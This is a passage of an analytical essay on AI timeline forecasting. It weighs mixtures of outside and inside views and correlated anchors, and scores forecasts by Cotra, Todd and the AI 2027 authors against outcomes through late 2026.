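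Kokotajlo complained in *Taboo “Outside View”* that many people take a few outside-view methods, add inside-view ones if they feel expert enough, and sum everything with intuitive weights. He pointed out that Tetlock does not advise this and that forecasting tournaments do not support it. His objection is strongest where the "outside" part is only a hunch. The tournaments do support combining many people's forecasts. According to Kokotajlo, the Good Judgment Project not only averaged forecasts but also "extremized" the result, pushing it away from 50%. This makes sense when several people each reach 70% from different evidence, because the combined evidence justifies more than 70%. If they have all read the same article, extremizing would make the forecast overconfident.

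The weights in a mixture should also change as evidence comes in. Davidson gives each version of his method a starting weight, then multiplies it by the probability that version assigned to no AGI by 2020. Suppose someone in 1956 had put equal weight on Laplace's rule and on a first-trial probability of 1/300. The probability of 64 years without AGI was only 1 in 65 under Laplace's rule and 82% under the alternative. By 2020, the weight on Laplace's rule should therefore have fallen from 50% to about 2%. The mixture then gives AGI a 4.5% chance by 2036, compared with 12% if the weights had stayed equal.

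For his overall forecast, Davidson initially gave 30% weight to each of his three kinds of trial and 10% to AGI being impossible. After updating, the mixture gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

Mixing whole distributions can move a median a long way. Suppose a model has 60% of the weight, and a base rate with the other 40% gives the milestone only a 5% chance by the relevant date. The base rate contributes 2 percentage points, so the model must contribute 48 for the mixture to reach 50%, which happens at the model's 80th percentile. In a forecast with a long tail, that can be decades after the median. Forecasters who publish a median only slightly later than their model's are in effect giving very little weight to base rates this low.

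### From a model's output to a belief

In December 2025 Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder to mid-2032, from the late 2030 given by the AI Futures Model. His main reasons were mistakes and limitations he did not yet know about, and a possible shortage of training data, which the model leaves out. He also moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He had made a similar adjustment before, moving the AI 2027 model's date for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030, and had come to think the later date looked more accurate.

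Kokotajlo moved all his model's dates back by a year, which put his median for the Automated Coder at 2030, and widened the distribution in both directions. After watching the previous five years of progress, he found it hard to believe that the milestone was more than five years away, but he decided that this intuition was probably wrong and mostly went with the model.

Both men soon moved the other way. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues reported medians of January 2030 for Lifland and November 2027 for Kokotajlo. Each is more than two years earlier than the forecaster's adjusted date from December, and also earlier than the model's date before he adjusted it. The milestone has not arrived, so nobody can say that the adjustments were mistakes, but the reversal shows how hard it is to guess the direction of an unknown error. A forecaster who knows only that her model may be wrong should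 widen its range. Moving the median later needs a further reason, such as the planning fallacy or a specific obstacle the model omits. Lifland's worry about training data is such a reason. Unknown mistakes justify a later median only if past models have tended to give dates that were too early.

### When agreement counts as evidence

Each of the AI Futures Project's forecasters weights the three anchors for the Automated Coder (time horizon, coding uplift and revenue), and the model combines the anchors into one forecast. Lifland and colleagues took the anchors' similar dates as a sign that their forecasts were robust. They also wrote that better evidence had made them somewhat more confident.

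The amount of confidence that agreement should add depends on how far the errors go together. If n estimates are equally uncertain and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. Three anchors with uncorrelated errors count as three. With a correlation of 0.5 they count as 1.5, and with 0.8 they count as about 1.15, which is hardly better than having one.

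Nobody has measured the correlation between these anchors, but it is probably high, because they use the same projections of computing power and research, and the same people chose their settings. They differ most in their assumptions about the milestone. The time horizon at which a company could do without human coders is a separate guess from the revenue that would go with it. The anchors' agreement is therefore some evidence that those guesses are consistent with one another, but almost no evidence about the shared projections. Agreement would be stronger evidence if outsiders chose the settings for each anchor without seeing the results of the other two.

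Forecasts of other technologies show the same problem. Moore's law, in its general form, predicts cost from the passage of time, while Wright's law predicts it from the total number of units ever made. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two laws' past errors and found that they had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases. When production grows steadily, time and total output rise together, so a forecaster learns little by checking one law against the other.

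An outside view can also share its inputs with the inside view it is supposed to check. Davidson's compute-based version of his base rate takes the future price of computation, the upper estimate of spending and the amount of computation in evolution from Cotra's draft report. Any agreement between that version and her model would therefore partly reflect her own numbers. His calendar-year version uses none of these inputs and gives AGI the lowest chance of his versions.

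## How driver-based forecasts have fared

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but researchers have scored technology forecasts made decades ago. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than expert opinion, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) checked predictions from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. They judged the predictions quite accurate overall, but accuracy differed greatly between information technologies and technologies meant to have physical effects.

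These findings favour forecasts built from measured drivers, but hit rates are hard to interpret. Most old forecasts include no probabilities. A perfectly calibrated forecaster should get about 18 of 20 predictions right if each has a 90% chance, but only about six if each has a 30% chance, and the bolder predictions may tell readers more. Reviewers also have to drop predictions too vague to judge, which may make whichever method produced most of them look better or worse. Kott and Perconti faced a further difficulty because they published two years before the date the predictions referred to.

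Errors are easier to trace in AI forecasts built from drivers because the assumptions are explicit. A forecaster may have listed the wrong drivers, misjudged how fast they would grow, or misjudged the level they must reach for the milestone to arrive.

### Cotra's forecast after six years

Cotra's 2020 report was wrong mainly about growth rates. Astral Codex Ten estimates that effective compute grew 10.7x a year, compared with the 3.6x forecast. On a logarithmic scale, faster algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the difference, and longer training runs for much of the rest.

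The required level of compute is still almost untested. GPT-3 took about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 2020. If effective compute kept growing at 10.7x a year until the end of 2026, the largest run would be equivalent to between 10<sup>29</sup> and 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is above the median of the lifetime anchor (10<sup>28</sup>), to which Cotra gave only 5% of the weight, and at least two orders of magnitude below the next anchor. Under nearly all of her distribution, there would be no transformative model yet, so the absence of one can't show whether the true requirement is 10<sup>31</sup> or 10<sup>37</sup>.

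With the faster growth rate and the same requirement, simple division gives a date of about 2032. In 2022, Cotra moved her forecast from 2050 to 2040, only part of the way to that date, but nobody knows whether growth this fast can last until 2032.

Her short-range forecasts have missed in both directions. In December 2024 she answered a survey about the coming year. She later scored her answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

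On 14 January 2026 she forecast that AI's time horizon at 50% success would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, which she raised slightly because recent progress might be faster. A month later, after METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead.

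The revision may have gone too far. According to Faisal, by November the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Forty hours was her original 80th percentile, and at the reported doubling time of 3.6 months, reaching 100 hours would take almost five more months. The measurements are too noisy to settle this, since METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is consistent with both her forecasts.

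### Todd's review and the forecasting panel

In March 2025 Benjamin Todd argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility because four drivers would keep working through 2028:

- pretraining
- reinforcement learning
- letting models compute for longer before they answer
- "agent scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks

Todd (2026) reviewed his forecasts that October in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. All four drivers were still working, but several of his numbers for them were too low. He counts about three of the article's informal projections as on track and three or four as too slow.

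From August 2025, he also made formal forecasts as a member of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

| Question | Todd's forecast | Other forecasters | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026; 97% in 2030 | Mostly lower than Todd | 40% at the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
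| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% by the end of 2026 | Well below Todd on average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 6 hours by the end of 2026 | Mostly 3 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 12% by 2027 | Mostly 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue of leading AI companies | $225 billion by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic | $100 billion for those two by July 2026 |

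The LiveCodeBench Pro result is higher than the 33% the institute reported for one quarter's problems, but both figures exceed the forecasts. Todd's revenue forecast is the only one that may prove too optimistic. Three of the five outcomes fell within his stated ranges, and the other two forecasts were much too slow.

Among the other groups Todd assesses, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd says that anyone who expected what those leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done well. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

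The largest miss was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a long-standing open problem was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. OpenAI claimed a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, though mathematicians may need years to validate it. Todd had expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. He misjudged what a high benchmark score would imply, and more careful estimates of growth rates would not have corrected that error.

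He attributes the other misses to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue, which often led him to forecast a point halfway between that trend and the old one. Cotra's 24-hour forecast came from the same kind of hedge. A forecaster who gives two trends equal weight can expect to miss whichever one holds, but the midpoint was a defensible best guess as long as the stated range covered both.

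The other reason is that he read benchmark scores on the wrong scale. He now thinks a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. A forecaster who assumes the same gain in points each year will greatly underestimate future scores on a benchmark where scores have only just started to rise.

The review is informal, and Todd chose which of his own and other people's forecasts to discuss. It also provides less evidence than the number of questions suggests, because one burst of progress raises scores in both mathematics and coding. If the errors on his five formal forecasts have a correlation of 0.5, the five provide less evidence than two independent forecasts would.

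Forecasts for 2025 alone missed in both directions. Respondents to a survey about that year expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for AI to fix, to reach 88%, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated the revenue of AI companies by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* suggests that forecasters as a group should not change their minds much after overshooting. "Almost everyone underestimated it" therefore fairly describes the 18 months to October 2026 on the measures Todd chose, but it is a poor guide to correcting the next forecast.

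### AI 2027 against its own calendar

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors score AI 2027 with a method that any dated scenario allows. A forecaster writes down a detailed trajectory and waits. If events roughly follow it, she estimates how fast they are moving compared with the scenario and stretches or shrinks the remaining dates to match:

new date = start date + (time the scenario allows / pace)

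If a scenario places a milestone 20 months after its start, the milestone arrives after 27 months when progress runs at 75% of the scenario's pace, and after 33 months at 60%.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario had predicted. At that pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. At 75%, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

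| Prediction in AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company's yearly revenue reaches $18 billion by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | Reached by October 2025 |
| The leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | Zero to two months |
| The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Anthropic earned about $65 billion |
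| China's government consolidates its AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of it |
| The leading company is secure against criminal syndicates and insiders | Not yet, in the group's view |

The worst numerical miss in August was on how much the public notices AI, where one survey showed no change. Lifland and colleagues suspect they chose a bad measure, since AI seems much more prominent than a year earlier. They were pleased with the early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation". They considered the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss, though its estimate of how far Chinese models trailed American ones seemed about right.

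The headline percentages depend on which predictions are counted and how they are averaged. In the first grading, averages across categories gave 58% to 66%, while the 15 separate predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred the category averages because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, which was mostly on pace. In August it dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so part of the rise from 65% may come from counting different predictions.

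Two of the components show how much the baseline matters. Time horizon at 80% success grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the group's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph the group published at the time, which contained an error. The figure for AI's speed-up of software research was 17%, which was disputed in the comments at Second Thoughts. The reply there attributed the low number mostly to a revised estimate of the starting level.

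Suppose, for example, that a scenario has research running 1.3 times as fast at the start and 1.5 times as fast a year later. The forecaster then decides that the true starting value was 1.1 and that it has since risen to 1.3. The speed-up has grown by as much as she predicted, but it has only reached the scenario's starting value, so by the scenario's calendar there has been no progress.

A pace below 100% is also consistent with the authors' own expectations. At publication, Astral Codex Ten described AI 2027 as something like an 80th percentile fast scenario. If the scenario's intelligence explosion comes in mid-2027 and Kokotajlo's median at the time was mid-2028, events moving at 69% of the scenario's pace would have matched his median.

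Rescaling assumes that all later developments will run at the same pace. The table gives little support for that, since revenue is far ahead of schedule while relations between governments have hardly followed the scenario. These differences matter because AI's help with research drives everything after 2026 in the scenario. That component was the furthest behind in February but appeared to be the furthest ahead by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's estimate of AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic was five months ahead of AI 2027. A forecast rescaled by August's 75% would have put it several months behind.

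### How the AI Futures Project's medians moved

The group has published its forecast dates often enough that outsiders can track each revision. In the table, AGI means AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI 2028 | AGI 2031 | The AI 2027 models, with extra time for what they leave out |
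| July and August 2025 | AGI end of 2029 | AGI 2033 | Lifland: corrections to the model, and METR's trial in which AI slowed developers down. Kokotajlo: a discussion with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | AGI around 2030 | AGI 2035 | Kokotajlo: events slower than the scenario. Lifland: early results from the new model |
| Winter 2025–26 | AGI December 2030; Automated Coder late 2029 | AGI January 2035; Automated Coder early 2032 | The finished AI Futures Model |
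| April 2026 | Automated Coder mid-2028 | Automated Coder mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizon |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder November 2027 | Automated Coder January 2030 | New anchors based on coding uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The Automated Coder dates for the winter come from the April update, which uses them as its starting point. They are slightly earlier than the dates published in December.

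The group's timelines lengthened in 2025 more because of changes to its equations than because of events. The AI Futures Model gave dates for full coding automation three to five years later than its predecessor. In the comparison that produced the five-year figure, the central run moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About three of those years came from the smaller role for AI's help and the addition of experiment compute, and one came from lower projections of computing power and staff. Revised settings added the last year, including about seven months because time horizon at 80% reliability had grown more slowly than expected. The group attributed only those seven months directly to a trend falling short. titotal's critique had prompted some earlier corrections.

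New data played a larger part in the April 2026 revision, which shortened timelines by about 18 months. AI Futures Project explained that METR had revised its measurements and that newly tested models had stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. They also cited the rapid growth in sales of coding agents.

At the same time, Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs, at 80% success, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removed about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate, so perhaps a third of his shift came from a new guess about the required horizon. He did not derive that guess from a measurement, and using the same model's performance to revise both the growth rate and the requirement risks counting one piece of evidence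 twice.

The dates moved less in August. Kokotajlo moved his model's date one month earlier to allow for the 75% pace of AI 2027. The group also stated for the first time that all its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Some of its earlier forecasts were unclear about this, so the older rows are harder to score.

### The November 2026 update

In the November update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", all the authors now think that a superhuman AI researcher, able to do all of a company's AI research, will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo had previously given this an even chance of happening by the end of 2028. thezvi quotes Lifland as saying his own median had been about 2030. The authors also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

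The calculation starts from METR's estimates that Anthropic's pace has doubled and that about 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. Lifland and colleagues treat this as a 1.7x speed-up from AI, which is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2<sup>0.8</sup>). Three months earlier, the forecast chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%, even under Kokotajlo's settings.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
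|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs that match a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

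Most of these methods use information from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent methods would be. The last method also relies on runs that were very unlikely under the model. It gives later dates if those runs must also match a 1.2x speed-up in May.

A measured result to which a model gave only a 4% probability can mean that the model is wrong or that the measurement is. Suppose METR's method would report a speed-up of at least 1.7x in 80% of cases where the true speed-up is that large, and in 10% of cases where it isn't. After such a report, someone who fully believed the 4% should give the large speed-up a probability of 0.032 / (0.032 + 0.096), or 25%. Lifland and colleagues updated much further, which is reasonable only if they had never trusted the model that much or if their other evidence was strong. The low end of METR's own range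 for the total speed-up is 1.3x. AI's contribution would then be only about 1.2x, close to the level the group had assumed for May.

The group published quickly because it thought the matter was urgent. It warned of possible modelling errors but thought they were unlikely to change the main conclusions, and it had no firm view on why its model had failed. thezvi agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and complained that people should have made many of these changes months earlier. One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) thought METR's heavily redacted report left out too much. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, drew the opposite conclusion from the autumn's data because AI's performance on real research tasks inside OpenAI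 had grown much more slowly than forecast.

thezvi's complaint fits a longer pattern. AI Futures Project records Lifland's AGI medians as 2060 in 2021, 2050 in 2022, 2038 at the start of 2024, 2032 at the end of that year and 2031 in April 2025. After the later dates of 2025, every update in 2026 moved earlier again. A forecaster who takes full account of each piece of evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her next change, so a long run in one direction suggests that each step was too small. Moves to later dates are less suspicious, because a median drifts later by itself when time passes and the milestone doesn't arrive. Still, these are few changes by one person, and the 2025 reversal would have embarrassed anyone who simply extended the run.

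### What short-range scores can show

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested whether accuracy over a few years identifies people whose long-range views deserve more trust. In 2025 it scored the near-term questions from its 2022 tournament. Four concerned AI, of which three were about benchmarks and one was about when AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average across these four, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to what happened, and domain experts 24.6%. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability to a gold medal by 2025, and domain experts 8.6%.

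Across all topics, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' near-term accuracy was not clearly related to their estimates of long-run risk. The tournament therefore gave no reason to trust either the worried or the unworried group more. This result may not fully apply to timelines, because the long-run questions were about catastrophe and extinction, and people who agree on when AGI will arrive can still disagree about whether it will cause a catastrophe.

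Epoch AI found that forecasters who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to expect faster near-term gains on benchmarks such as FrontierMath. Rapid gains would therefore lend some support to their early dates. But Epoch AI's author points out that someone can expect rapid gains and still forecast a late date if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to what AI can really do. He calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a company with later timelines.

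A hypothetical example shows how much this limits the evidence. A forecaster assigns a 40% probability to the view that AI progresses quickly and AGI requires little more progress than current trends will soon deliver. The forecaster assigns 30% to a second view, that progress is slow, and 30% to a third, that progress is as fast as in the first but AGI requires far more of it.

| View | Before | Chance of the last two years' results | After |
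|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, low requirement | 40% | 60% | 53% |
| Slow progress | 30% | 10% | 7% |
| Fast progress, high requirement | 30% | 60% | 40% |

Two years of fast results almost eliminate the slow view but raise the probability of an early date only from 40% to 53%. The two remaining views predict the same benchmark scores, so correct short-range forecasts of those scores cannot distinguish between them, however many there are. Only results that depend on the requirement can, such as whether companies with very high coding uplift still need their engineers.

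The November update should provide such a result unusually soon. All its authors thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely to appear by the end of 2027 if development continued at full speed. If that condition holds and none appears, a single miss at, say, 60% probability would be weak evidence against their judgement in general. It would be stronger evidence against their estimate of the required level if research had kept accelerating in the meantime. The forecast also assumes no deliberate slowdown, but its authors are campaigning for one. If governments or companies slow development substantially, nobody will be able to score the forecast.
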